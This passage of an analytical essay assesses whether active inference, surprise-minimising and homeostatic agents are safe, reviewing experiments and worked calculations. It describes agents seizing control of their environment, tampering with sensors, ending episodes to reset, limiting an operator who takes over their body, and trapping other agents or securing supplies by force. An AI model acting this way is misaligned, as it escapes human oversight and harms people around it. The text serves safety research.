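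If one of the wrong tiles is a pit with a preferred probability of one in a million, the unfamiliar sequence's risk rises to 11.7 nats. This is still lower than the known route's risk, even though the agent predicts a one-in-nine chance of being in the pit after each move. The novelty terms would favour the unfamiliar sequence further.

Intermediate goals solve this problem because the known route then matches the preferences at every step. Two other features reduced the problem's effect in the experiment. The agents also scored each sequence on its variational free energy, which penalised sequences with uncertain results. And they took the action with the most support across all sequences, so one overrated sequence couldn't determine the action alone. Neither feature is part of the risk term, so a designer can't rely on that term alone to keep an agent on familiar paths.

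Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They compare hard preferences to sparse rewards, soft preferences to dense rewards, and intermediate goals to reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for progress. This fits the formal results, so a designer who chooses a bad intermediate goal should expect an active inference agent to pursue it much as a reward maximiser would.

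### Curiosity in neural networks

An agent in a nine-tile grid can keep its probabilities in tables, but one that sees images needs neural networks to estimate those probabilities, and it may lose its information-seeking drive as a result. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built such agents piece by piece to find out which parts worked.

The agents saw a picture of a simple shape and could move it up, down, left or right. They had to move it across the bottom of the image near the correct corner. The reward depended on how close to that corner the shape crossed, and an agent that hadn't crossed after 50 moves lost a point. Over 500,000 training iterations, a standard reward-maximising learner called a deep Q-network collected about 50,000 points, while an agent that acted at random lost about 7,000.

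Champion and colleagues tried five scores, one using reward alone and four combining reward with different versions of the information term. Only the agent that scored reward alone solved the task, and even it failed when it sampled its actions from a softmax.

The agent that minimised expected free energy moved down almost every time. Always moving down scored zero on average, because the shape was equally likely to start on the left or the right, while repeating any other move used up the time limit and lost a point. Moving down repeatedly also made that action's results easy to predict. The information term, as implemented, favoured actions that led to beliefs matching the agent's forecast, so the agent kept choosing the action it could already predict and stopped exploring.

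When Champion and colleagues added 1% of the information term to an agent that had maximised reward for 200,000 iterations, its reward fell sharply. They then examined the formula in small models with exact tables and found that it could encourage or discourage exploration, depending on how its distributions differed. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, they explain that the agent keeps exploring if every part of the information term comes from its own forecast.

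They also built fifteen versions of a complete agent with a separate network for choosing actions. Only one, which maximised reward alone, got through training without a numerical breakdown, and it did no better than chance. These failures count against Wilson and colleagues' claim, in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, that the decision mechanism is never at fault. The agent that kept moving down had the same preferences as the one that succeeded, and the fault was in how the program scored its actions. However, the failures don't prove that neural active inference agents can't explore.

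### Agents that learn what to prefer

Preferences are also harder to specify when an agent sees images. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) notes that designers rarely specify preferred observations in such settings, because the agent would have trouble matching them. Many researchers instead take the reward from an existing reinforcement learning environment and treat its highest value as the preferred observation, so the agent's preference effectively works as a reward.

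The alternative is to let the agent learn its preferences. Sajid and colleagues tried this in a game set on a frozen lake, where a player normally looks for a Frisbee and avoids holes. Without a reward for reaching the Frisbee, agents could become "hole-seeking or Frisbee-seeking". *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), by Sajid and other colleagues, describes Pepper, a method for agents with neural networks. Pepper uses no reward in training or testing. Its agents learned either to explore or to pursue what they already preferred, depending on how predictable their environment was.

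Whether such preferences remain stable depends on how firmly the agent holds them at the start. Suppose an agent counts how often it has seen each of two outcomes, prefers them in proportion to those counts, and can produce each as often as it prefers. If it starts with a count of one for each, its preference for either outcome eventually settles, but is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Ten identical agents would end up preferring ten different mixtures, mostly because of their early experiences.

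If agents start with 50 of each, the result is more predictable, and about 95% of them would settle between 40% and 60%. But such high starting counts also make an agent learn slowly when its preferences are wrong. Shin and colleagues reduce the role of luck by having the agent learn its preferences from expert demonstrations, though these can guide it only in situations like those the experts faced.

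### Learning games in 10,000 steps

The best-known recent system is AXIOM, which VERSES researchers describe in *AXIOM* (2025). It divides each image into objects, learns how they move and interact, and adds parts to its model when the existing ones don't fit what it observes. The researchers tested it on ten simple arcade-style games of their own design, in ten runs of 10,000 steps per game. They compared it with BBF, which learns without a model of the world, and DreamerV3, which learns one with a large neural network.

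These are the average total scores in six of the games:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |

AXIOM learned some games much faster than BBF and DreamerV3. The researchers write that it matched or beat both in every game, but its averages were lower than theirs in Cross and Drive. The comparison also covers only early learning. With more steps, BBF and DreamerV3 improved in the games where they had at first done no better than chance.

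AXIOM's success supports the safety case for active inference less than it seems to, because AXIOM resembles a reward maximiser with an exploration bonus. Its planning score adds the game reward it expects to the information it expects to gain about its model's parameters. The score has no term for matching a distribution of outcomes, the feature that kept the boiler regulator with a 99% target from seizing control.

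Removing that bonus for information gain raised the average score in eight of the ten games, although several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers explain that information gain draws the agent to informative states that carry negative rewards. In an arcade game this lowers the score, but a robot that explored in the same way could damage something.

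AXIOM does support the claim that people can inspect these agents. Its model has between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million, and the researchers could plot where on the screen the model predicted rewards and punishments. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM's performance dipped and then recovered. They could prevent the dip by having the model identify objects by shape alone. This is a small example of people correcting an agent's beliefs by hand, though they didn't try to correct its goals.

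Da Costa and colleagues cite AXIOM in *Possible Principles* as evidence that key components of their plan for aligned agents are practical. AXIOM supports the part about learning the structure of the world. The part about protecting people is still only an outline, since AXIOM's objective contains nothing like their measure of harm.

### Robots, networks and conversations

*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) reports experiments with a physical robot that moved coloured balls and opened or closed a lid. The robot succeeded in 70.7% of trials, compared with 24.4% for a neural controller that did not use active inference and 51.2% for a version without a hierarchical world model. The full system closed the lid every time but moved the red ball correctly in only 61.4% of trials. Some of its predicted images contradicted what the robot saw at the start, perhaps because the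 model had learned false connections for combinations of actions and surroundings missing from its training. An agent that judges danger by its predictions would be least reliable in situations its training did not cover.

*Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes work at a larger scale, but in simulation. One active inference model selects skills and another controls the robot's whole body, which lets the robot recover when a step fails. The system outperformed established methods on three long household-style tasks. Pezzato and colleagues call this the first demonstration that active inference can handle modern robotics benchmarks. Recovery from failure is useful, but a robot that keeps retrying may also work around a person who stopped it on purpose, unless it can tell a deliberate stop from a failure.

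De Vries uses the example of a robot football team to make the engineering case for active inference, but doesn't compare it with other methods on any benchmark. De Vries also calls the proposed computations "interruptible", meaning that a robot short of time or power can stop calculating early and act on a rough answer, not that it would let someone switch it off.

*BRAIN* (2026) describes a narrower application, an agent that divides a mobile network's capacity among "slices", or virtual networks for different services. Its preferences are the service targets. It scores plans one step ahead, so it has little reason to gain control for later use. But it may give a slice extra capacity just to see whether performance improves, and this exploration can affect the service other users get.

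*JAXbounce* (2026) presents a game similar to Pong as a step beyond low-dimensional environments, which suggests that the field usually works with even simpler ones. The agent prefers its collision signal to be close to 1, and in the game it can achieve this only by hitting the ball. If it could also tamper with the signal, it would have the same reason to do so as the greenhouse controller had to jam its thermometer.

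Researchers have begun to use these objectives with language models too. The agent in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) chooses its next move in a conversation using expected free energy. It favours moves that should help it learn more about the user and steer the interaction towards preferred states. A good tutor and a manipulative salesperson both do this, and which one the agent resembles depends on the states its designer prefers. Wen's more ambitious design has not been tested.

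### The missing safety tests

Nobody appears to have published a test of an active inference agent on shutdown, side effects or reward hacking, or a test designed to measure unsafe exploration. The closest thing to a safety experiment is van de Laar and colleagues' simulation of a drone that had to stay above a minimum height.

Suitable tests exist. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the AI Safety Gridworlds, small environments that each give an agent one opportunity to misbehave. In one, the agent can avoid or disable an off-switch. In another, it is supposed to water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all look watered. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recordings of language-model agents working in six scenarios and examines the reasons the agents give when they don't comply.

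The gridworlds are small enough for existing active inference planners. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) runs language models in five of them, each with 25 to 56 tiles. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight down earns 45 visible points, while a detour that pushes it sideways earns 43. A hidden score that counts side effects is 35 for the first route and 43 for the second.

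The theory suggests that an active inference agent would usually take the shorter route if its preferences covered only the visible points. If its designer turns each point into one nat of log-preference and the result of each route is certain, the shorter route scores two nats higher. An agent that chooses with a softmax at a precision of one would take that route 88% of the time, and an agent that always picks the best plan would take it every time. The agent could pass the test if its preferences also covered the box, but it would then pass because of the preferences its designer gave it.

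Another environment could show a clearer difference between the frameworks. In it, an item on the way to the goal gives five extra points but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. An active inference agent that sees its position directly scores actions higher when their outcomes are more varied. If it knows what the item does and stands on open floor with four directions to move in, the randomness adds about 1.4 nats to the score on the next step. Losing control of its actions could therefore make the item more attractive to this agent, whereas a plain reward maximiser would weigh only the extra points and the disrupted route. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

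Wilson and colleagues come closest to measuring an agent's control over its environment. They use empowerment, defined as the maximum information that the agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. In a small T-shaped maze with three actions, the agent starts with 1 bit of empowerment, because it can't yet predict any difference between the two arms. This falls to 0 once it is stuck in an arm. If it checks the cue first, it has 1.58 bits, because all three actions then lead to different, predictable results. They conclude that minimising free energy can increase an agent's control even if nobody gives it control as a goal.

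This supports the critics' view of curiosity, and Friston co-wrote the paper. But the evidence is slight. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand, and they acknowledge that in the standard version of the maze, which distinguishes 24 observations, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent checks the cue. They also argue that physical constraints become less effective as agents gain empowerment, so overseers will have to shape the agents' preferences instead. A maze with three actions can't establish that, but if it were true, people would depend even more heavily on getting the agents' preferences right.

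### From small agents to large ones

A single correctly built agent that disabled its off-switch in a 56-tile grid would refute the claim that active inference makes agents safe by construction. A small agent that left the switch alone would prove much less, because a larger one might plan better ways around it.

Small models also help researchers find the causes of an agent's behaviour. A researcher can calculate every score exactly, remove one term and run the agent again, as Champion and colleagues did when they traced their agents' lack of curiosity to the information term. A similar simulation of the boiler regulator could keep its model and options fixed, vary the target between 99% and 99.9%, with and without the entropy term, and record when the regulator seized control.

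However, a test can show restraint only if the agent is able to misbehave. None of the 256 action sequences in the nine-tile grid disables a switch or deceives anyone, so the agents' good behaviour there is not evidence of restraint. Test episodes must also be long enough. With a 99% target and a small risk of permanent shutdown, the boiler regulator seized control only when it planned hundreds of steps ahead, and five-step episodes would never have exposed this.

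Testing for rare failures takes many more runs than researchers usually report. If an agent completes ten independent runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible in a gridworld but much harder with a physical robot.

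Even then, the result would apply only to the agent that researchers tested. Replacing tables with neural networks made a term meant to produce curiosity suppress it instead, and a safeguard could fail in the same way. Researchers would need to test each larger version separately, again with the off-switch and the tempting shortcut.

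## Experiments with learning agents that minimise surprise

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train agents to keep their observations predictable. These agents try to lower surprise but lack the other parts of active inference. The researchers mostly wanted them to learn useful skills without a task reward, but the results also show how such agents behave when other things in their environment move, shoot or fall.

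### How SMiRL works

Berseth, Geng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, surprise minimising reinforcement learning, in *SMiRL* (2019). They designed it for unstable environments, where unexpected things happen even if the agent does nothing. Their example is a robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter is surprising at first, but conditions inside it are more predictable.

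At each step of an episode:

1. The agent takes an action and observes the new state, s.
2. It gets the reward ln p(s), where p is a probability distribution that it fits to the states it has seen so far in the episode. Familiar states therefore earn more than unusual ones.
3. It adds the new state to its record and refits p.
4. It feeds the parameters of p and the number of steps so far into its policy, together with the next observation.

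The last step matters because the same state can earn different rewards depending on what came before. With the parameters in its input, the agent can tell the current reward for a state, so standard learning algorithms work. It can also learn to accept some surprise now to make later states familiar.

The distribution can be very simple. In Tetris, it records how often each square of the board has held a block and treats the squares as independent. For images and robot joints, it consists of a separate bell curve for each number in the data.

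Suppose the greenhouse controller learned this way, could see the greenhouse's state directly, and had found it cold on eight of the first ten steps. The next step would then have a surprise of 0.22 nats if cold and 1.61 if warm. If the controller keeps the greenhouse cold for the next 90 steps, its total surprise over those steps is 4.9 nats. If it uses the heater to keep the greenhouse warm instead, the total is 23.7. The controller therefore leaves the heater off, since most of its past observations were of a cold greenhouse.

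### Staying out of trouble

In Berseth and colleagues' experiments, the familiar states were often safe ones. Their agent learned to play a small version of Tetris without losing, and did about as well as an agent trained directly to survive. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and to stay on a pedestal while the simulator pushed it and threw boxes at it. Curiosity-driven agents, which seek out unfamiliar states, jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

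Berseth and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the states that agents visited. The table compares a random agent, SMiRL and a curiosity-driven method called random network distillation (RND). Lower values mean more predictable states. Values can be negative because some of the quantities are continuous.

| Game | Random | RND | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *Defend the Line* | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
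| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| *Assault* | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 |
| *Berzerk* | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| *River Raid* | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

SMiRL made the first three games much more predictable but barely changed *Berzerk*, and in *River Raid* it did slightly worse than chance.

When Berseth and colleagues added the surprise reward to an ordinary task reward, agents learned harder tasks faster and fell or died less often. Berseth and colleagues suggest the surprise reward might also limit the damage from a badly specified task reward by discouraging unusual behaviour. This is some of the best experimental support for the proponents' view, although the agents were reward maximisers with an extra term in their reward.

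*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) applies a related idea to agents that work around people. Its agents trade off reward against the long-run unpredictability of their trajectories. In robotics and driving tasks, they became much more predictable while earning nearly as much reward. But if a trajectory includes what nearby people do, an agent could also make it more predictable by restricting what those people can do.

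SMiRL's results were good, but Berseth and colleagues report in an appendix that agents could keep surprise low by ending the episode early. In Doom, agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible because that returned them to a familiar starting position, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could quickly stack its pieces in one tower and lose, so the researchers changed the game to clear a full board without ending the episode or resetting the agent's record.

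So the agents avoided death when it led to unfamiliar states and sought it when it led to familiar ones. Unlike the boiler regulator, an agent like this might not resist being switched off, but it might also crash a vehicle if that were the quickest way to get a reset. This problem affects the humanoid results less. With fixed-length episodes, SMiRL still reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal, though it struggled on a moving treadmill.

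SMiRL agents also acted on their surroundings. In Tetris they cleared rows, which is harmless. In the Atari game *Assault*, the agent hid on the left of the screen and shot ships, and in *Carnival* it reduced the number of moving objects. Escaping, where possible, could also reduce surprise. In a maze with pursuing enemies, an agent with an added exploration bonus learned to search for the door to a safe room, accepting more surprise on the way.

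### Finding things and holding them still

SMiRL assumes that the agent sees the whole state. If its view is limited, it can make its observations predictable by looking away. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tried to prevent this with an agent that learns a model of the world from images and maintains a belief about what it can't see, such as where a moving object has gone.

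In one paper, the objective is to minimise the entropy of the agent's beliefs, averaged over the whole episode. The paper gives the example of an agent in a field with a goat. When the goat wanders out of view, the agent no longer knows where the goat is. To reduce this uncertainty for good, the agent finds the goat and builds a fence around it.

A particle that moves at random among ten cells makes the objective easier to see. The table gives the values in nats, ignoring the time the agent takes to get into position:

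| What the agent does | Entropy of its current belief | Entropy of its average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Hides in another room | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Watches the particle | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| Freezes the particle | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An agent could know where the particle is just by watching it, but to lower the entropy of its average belief, it has to stop the particle from moving.

The reward that Rhinehart and colleagues use in practice is slightly different:

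reward = −KL( current belief ‖ average belief )

In this example, hiding and freezing both earn zero, because the hiding agent's current belief is as vague as its average one. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee the agent will look for the particle. A variant rewards the agent for holding beliefs that are probable under its average belief, which favours freezing, and adds a bonus for information about the current state.

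They tested these rewards in three environments. The first has an empty room next to a busy one with two or five moving particles, which the agent can freeze by "tagging" them. The second is a Doom arena where the agent can turn and shoot approaching monsters, and the third is a large room with a bouncing box that the agent can freeze or trap. In each, the agent sees only part of the environment and gets no task reward. A separate exploration policy collects extra experience for training the model.

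Agents trained with the main reward, or with the variant and its bonus, learned to find and freeze the particles, capture the box and shoot the monsters. They controlled these objects better than the other learning agents. SMiRL tended to hide from anything that moved. An agent rewarded only for information about the current state found the moving objects and kept them in view, but mostly left them alone.

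Agents with the main reward usually froze the box. Agents with the information bonus tended to pin it against a wall without freezing it, so that it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement supplied more information. If so, the bonus gave agents a reason to confine the box while letting it move, and did not make them less controlling.

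They also warn that if several real-world robots had these objectives, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to become less uncertain about them. They add that an agent without safeguards might learn to "trap or destroy" living things around it, unless it predicted that cooperation would reduce future uncertainty more. They didn't test either prediction, but both extend the behaviour they saw with particles and monsters.

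This is direct evidence for the critics' claim that an agent can make its world predictable by controlling it. It doesn't show how often agents would do this, because the researchers chose environments with objects that the agents could control. They also gave the agents actions such as "tag" and "shoot", but didn't reward them for using those actions. The comparison with SMiRL suggests that hiding may stop working as agents get better at representing what they can't see.

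### Two policies in one body

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, took a different approach to agents that hide. They define a dark room formally as a hidden state whose observations are as predictable as those of any state in the environment:

H(O|s) = the minimum of H(O|s′) over all states s′

They assume that each observation can come from only one hidden state. The entropy of everything the agent observes then splits into two parts:

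H(observations) = average of H(O|s) + H(states visited)

An agent that maximises the total can get stuck watching flashing lights because they make the first part large. An agent that minimises the total settles in a dark room, where the first part is as small as possible and the second is zero.

Their remedy is a game between two policies that take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy's reward is the log-probability of what it observes, as in SMiRL. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of the Control policy's, so it is rewarded for leaving the agent where the Control policy's observations will be surprising.

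Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the game takes the agent within T steps of every state. The main condition is that, from every state, the Control policy can reach a dark room in exactly T steps and return just as quickly. If the Control policy always ends its turn in a dark room, the first part of the sum is constant. The Explore policy can then increase the total only by making the agent end up in many different dark rooms. This solves the problem of staying in one place, but the guarantee covers only how much of the world the agent visits, not what it does there.

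In four simulated rooms, some empty and some with flashing lights, SMiRL stayed in the empty ones or turned to face a wall. The two-policy agent visited all four rooms during training. It also earned more game reward than the other methods in three of four Atari games, although the plots compare only the best three of six training runs for each method.

A smaller experiment is more relevant to safety. The agent began in a noisy room with an open door to a dark one. The Control policy first learned to go to the dark room. The Explore policy then learned to return to the noisy room and move as far from the door as possible, leaving the Control policy too little time to get back to the dark room. In response, the Control policy learned to go to the dark room and lock the door before the Explore policy's turn.

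The Control policy was limiting what another decision-maker could do with the body they shared. A robot trained this way would have a similar incentive to limit a human operator who sometimes took it over and put it in unfamiliar situations. The analogy is imperfect, because the Explore policy was trained to cause surprise, whereas an operator might do so only by accident. But the Control policy's reward depended only on how predictable its observations were, so whether the surprise was deliberate would have made no difference.

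In another test, a switch stopped the lights from changing colour. SMiRL and the two-policy agent both learned to use it, while RND never did. When the researchers cleared the two-policy agent's record of past observations after each pair of turns, it used the switch more often than SMiRL, probably because it no longer had familiar states to return to.

### More surprise or less

Later researchers tried to combine both drives in one agent. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained one part of an agent to maximise surprise and another to minimise it. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose between the two at the start of each episode. It learns which choice is better from this signal:

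feedback = | H(agent) − H(random agent) | / H(random agent)

Here H is the entropy of the states visited in an episode. The signal rewards influence over the environment, whether that influence lowers or raises entropy. If a random agent's entropy is 10, an entropy of 6 earns 0.4 and an entropy of 12 earns 0.2, so the agent would learn to lower entropy.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the agent in a static maze and in a game with randomly moving butterflies. An agent that only minimised surprise stood still in the maze but caught the butterflies, because this removed a source of variation. An agent that only maximised surprise solved the maze and avoided the butterflies. The adaptive agent solved the maze and, on a large map, caught more than half the butterflies.

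The adaptive agent treated the butterflies differently depending on how many there were. When they were sparse, a random agent caught few of them, so catching them made the biggest difference to entropy. When they were very dense, even a random agent caught many, so the adaptive agent learned to avoid them. The butterflies' welfare played no part in either case. An agent with this same objective could therefore be harmless in one environment and destructive in another.

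Results for the same drive also vary between experiments. Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL performed best in *Freeway*, an Atari game about crossing a road, but Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimiser scored zero in it. Small differences in how researchers process images, reset the agent's record or select training runs may determine whether the agent does anything useful.

The newest of these methods needs no switch between drives. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, describe PRIME, which aims to maximise

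information about how the world works − λ × randomness of the next state

The weight λ sets how strongly the agent avoids randomness. At first, the information term leads it to explore. As it learns, that term shrinks and the agent increasingly prefers actions with predictable results. It has no preferences about outcomes. Furutanpey and Dustdar tested it on small versions of the butterfly game and the maze, with 15 training runs for each method:

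| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

RND did well in both games through curiosity alone, which weakens the older view that an agent needs to minimise surprise in one and maximise it in the other. PRIME's butterfly catching also came mainly from curiosity. Its measure of novelty included the number of butterflies left, so each catch took it into less familiar states. A drive for information can therefore also lead an agent to remove things from its surroundings. By the end of training, PRIME's success rate in the maze dropped to 4%, as the theory predicts for an agent with nothing left to learn and no reason to want the exit.

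Wang found that language-model agents rewarded for accurate predictions collapsed at every model size and every fixed reward weight tested. The only schedule that avoided the collapse withdrew the prediction reward early, while it was still helping. A more capable agent rewarded for predictability may therefore still end up doing nothing useful, though it may instead control its environment.

### How far the results apply to active inference

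Berseth and colleagues note that many active inference agents have a fixed target, whereas SMiRL estimates its target from the states it visits. Bad early experiences can therefore give a SMiRL agent a bad target, as in the cold greenhouse. A designer can reduce this risk by putting desired states into the agent's record before it starts. In Tetris, Berseth and colleagues added pictures of a box and a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble them. When they added recordings of walking, the humanoid learned to walk faster and fell less.

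A more important difference for safety is that SMiRL's objective still rewards tighter control after a soft target has been met. Suppose SMiRL ran the boiler from the earlier example and had learned that ordinary running keeps the pressure in range 99% of the time. Its average surprise would be 0.056 nats per step. If it seized control and kept the pressure in range 99.9% of the time, the average would eventually fall to 0.008. Over 1,000 steps at those rates, seizing control would gain it 48 nats. For the active inference regulator with a fixed 99% target, ordinary running was better by 6.7 nats.

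The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the proponents' strongest case, in which an agent matches a soft target and gains nothing from further control. They provide more evidence about agents with hard targets, or with targets that harden as the world becomes more predictable.

The environments also limit what the experiments can show about the scale of the danger. Rhinehart and colleagues' larger particle world measured 15 cells by 15 and offered six actions, one of which froze particles. An agent with so few choices can learn to control its surroundings by trial and error. A robot in a building would have many more ways to make its day predictable, including keeping to a routine or asking people about their plans. None of the experiments let an agent choose between asking someone to keep still and forcing them to.

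## Homeostatic reinforcement learning as a comparison

VERSES attributes its agents' restraint to homeostatic objectives, but that argument doesn't require free energy. If an agent is safe because its objective penalises excess, a reward maximiser with the same kind of objective should be just as safe. Neuroscientists have already described such an agent in homeostatic reinforcement learning, where the reward is how much closer an internal variable moves to its set-point, or target value, such as 37 °C for body temperature.

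### Reward as a fall in drive

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out to explain where an animal's rewards come from. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes rewards as given. Older models of homeostasis trigger a correction whenever a variable strays from its set point, but they don't explain how an animal learns where to find food. Keramati and Gutkin define reward by the body's needs and use a standard algorithm for learning.

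They describe the animal's condition as a list of levels, h, each with its own set-point, h\*. The drive, D, measures how far the levels are from their set-points overall:

D = ( Σ |h\* − h|ⁿ )^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

The sum runs over all regulated variables, and n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. When n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single variable is the squared distance.

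Suppose the set-point is 10 and the level is 6, so the drive is 16. A meal of 3 raises the level to 9 and cuts the drive to 1, for a reward of 15. A second meal of 3 raises the level to 12 and the drive to 4, for a reward of −3. The agent maximises reward and still does best to stop after one meal.

It also gains nothing by starving itself to earn rewards for eating. Letting the level drop from 10 to 6 loses 16 units of reward, and eating enough to return to 10 earns 16, but that reward is discounted because it comes later. An agent that was rewarded for improvements and not penalised for setbacks would have a reason to starve itself, like the laundry robot that soils clean clothes.

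Keramati and Gutkin prove that collecting reward and staying near the set-point are the same objective. In a plan that ends at the set-point, each level along the way counts twice, as a cost when the agent arrives and as a credit, multiplied by the discount factor γ, when it leaves. What remains is

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The agent can't change its starting drive, so the plan with the most reward is the one with the least total deviation.

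The proof requires discounting. An agent at level 6 could go straight to 10 for a reward of 16. It could also fall to 0 first, for a reward of −84, and then climb to 10 for a reward of 100. Without discounting, both routes total 16, although the second might kill an animal. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the second route totals only 6.

### The same curve under two names

An active inference designer would express the same target as a bell-shaped preference distribution centred on 10. With a variance of v, its logarithm is

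ln P(h|C) = −(h − 10)²/(2v) + constant

If v is one half, the log-preference is minus the squared distance. The first meal raises it by 15 nats and the second lowers it by 3. Keramati and Gutkin point out this equivalence and propose that their drive is the same quantity as surprise in the free energy framework. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) extends their model to the brain's reward circuits and also interprets choosing and learning as minimising surprise. Kiefer describes the preference distributions in active inference as models of homeostatic set-points.

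The two kinds of agent therefore share some of their caution. At a level of 10, where drive is zero, an even gamble between gaining and losing 3 has an expected drive of 9, so the reward maximiser declines it. The active inference agent also declines, because the gamble's entropy offsets only 0.69 of the 9 nats by which its outcomes are worse. The set-point makes an uneventful step the best available outcome, whereas the preferences in the T-maze rank a large win above it. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same caution from experience, coming to prefer a compartment with steady food over one with the same average amount but larger swings.

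They also argue that such agents learn to avoid extremes without visiting them. An untrained agent moves at random, so it is unlikely to take many steps in the same direction, and each time it returns to a level it remembers that moving further from the set-point was punishing. In a simulation of 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set-point, none strayed more than 61 units from it in 1,500 trials. However, every action changed the level by exactly one unit. An agent that can reach a fatal level in a single action is not first punished for smaller moves towards it.

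Active inference adds an explicit treatment of uncertainty. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the agent reads its own levels without error, and leave noisy readings to future work. Suppose the level is equally likely to be 6 or 14. A meal of 4 would raise it to 10 or 18, which gives an expected drive of 32. Waiting leaves the drive at 16. If the agent can test the level first and eat only when it is low, the expected drive falls to 8. As in Kuhn's maze, a reward maximiser that tracked the same uncertainty would also run the test.

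### Appetite and supply

A set-point limits how much of the regulated quantity the agent wants, but the theory's treatment of anticipation suggests that it doesn't limit what the agent will do to secure the supply.

Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the rats learned to counteract the drop. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response, acting before its temperature changed. An agent at its set-point, with no drive, can therefore still have reason to act.

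Consider an agent that regular deliveries keep at a level of 10. Each day there is a small chance that deliveries will end for good, which would drop the level to 0 and raise the drive to 100. With γ at 0.999, the expected losses are:

| Daily chance that deliveries end | Expected loss of reward | Gain from making it ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.0 | 40.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
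| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Another meal of 3 would give this agent a reward of −9, so it has no incentive to eat. Yet the first round of securing its supply earns nearly three times the reward of the meal it ate when hungry. It might do this by signing a contract with a second supplier or by taking over the depot and locking everyone else out, and both would earn the same reward.

The last column supports the proponents in one respect. Each round is worth less than the one before, so if each round carries a penalty of one unit of reward, the agent stops after two. An agent that wanted as much food as possible would also keep looking for more food. But two rounds may be enough to do serious harm, and the stopping point depends on the size of the penalty for control.

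A designer can lower these stakes by discounting more heavily. With γ at 0.9, the expected loss in the first row falls from 50 to 1, but the agent then neglects dangers that develop slowly. The designer can also cap the drive, which otherwise has no upper limit because it is a squared distance. A cap of 10 reduces the expected loss in the first row to 5. But the drive is then the same at a level of 6 as at a level of 0, so an agent that is already badly off has no reason to avoid getting worse.

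In Keramati and Gutkin's model, value passes from food to whatever predicts food. They consider this a strength because it explains why people work for money, which reduces no drive directly. But the set-point applies to food, and nothing in the definition sets a level at which the agent has enough money. An agent that expects to need food for a long time can find a use for a great deal of money.

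### Several needs at once

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2017 that homeostatic goals would make AI less dangerous. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025) gives the current version of the argument and also draws on a 2018 proposal for making such agents easy to correct and interrupt. Living things keep many variables within a range, and too much of something good harms the objective it was supposed to serve. Bounding each objective lowers its stakes, so the agent has less reason to go to extremes. For open-ended instrumental goods such as money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns.

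In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose the agent at level 6 is also thirsty, with its water level 6 units below its set-point. The combined drive is √(4⁴ + 6⁴), or 39.4. The meal that was worth 15 without thirst is now worth 3.4, while drinking 3 units of water is worth 21, so the agent drinks first. A neglected need eventually outweighs the rest, so the agent can't pursue one objective forever at the expense of the others.

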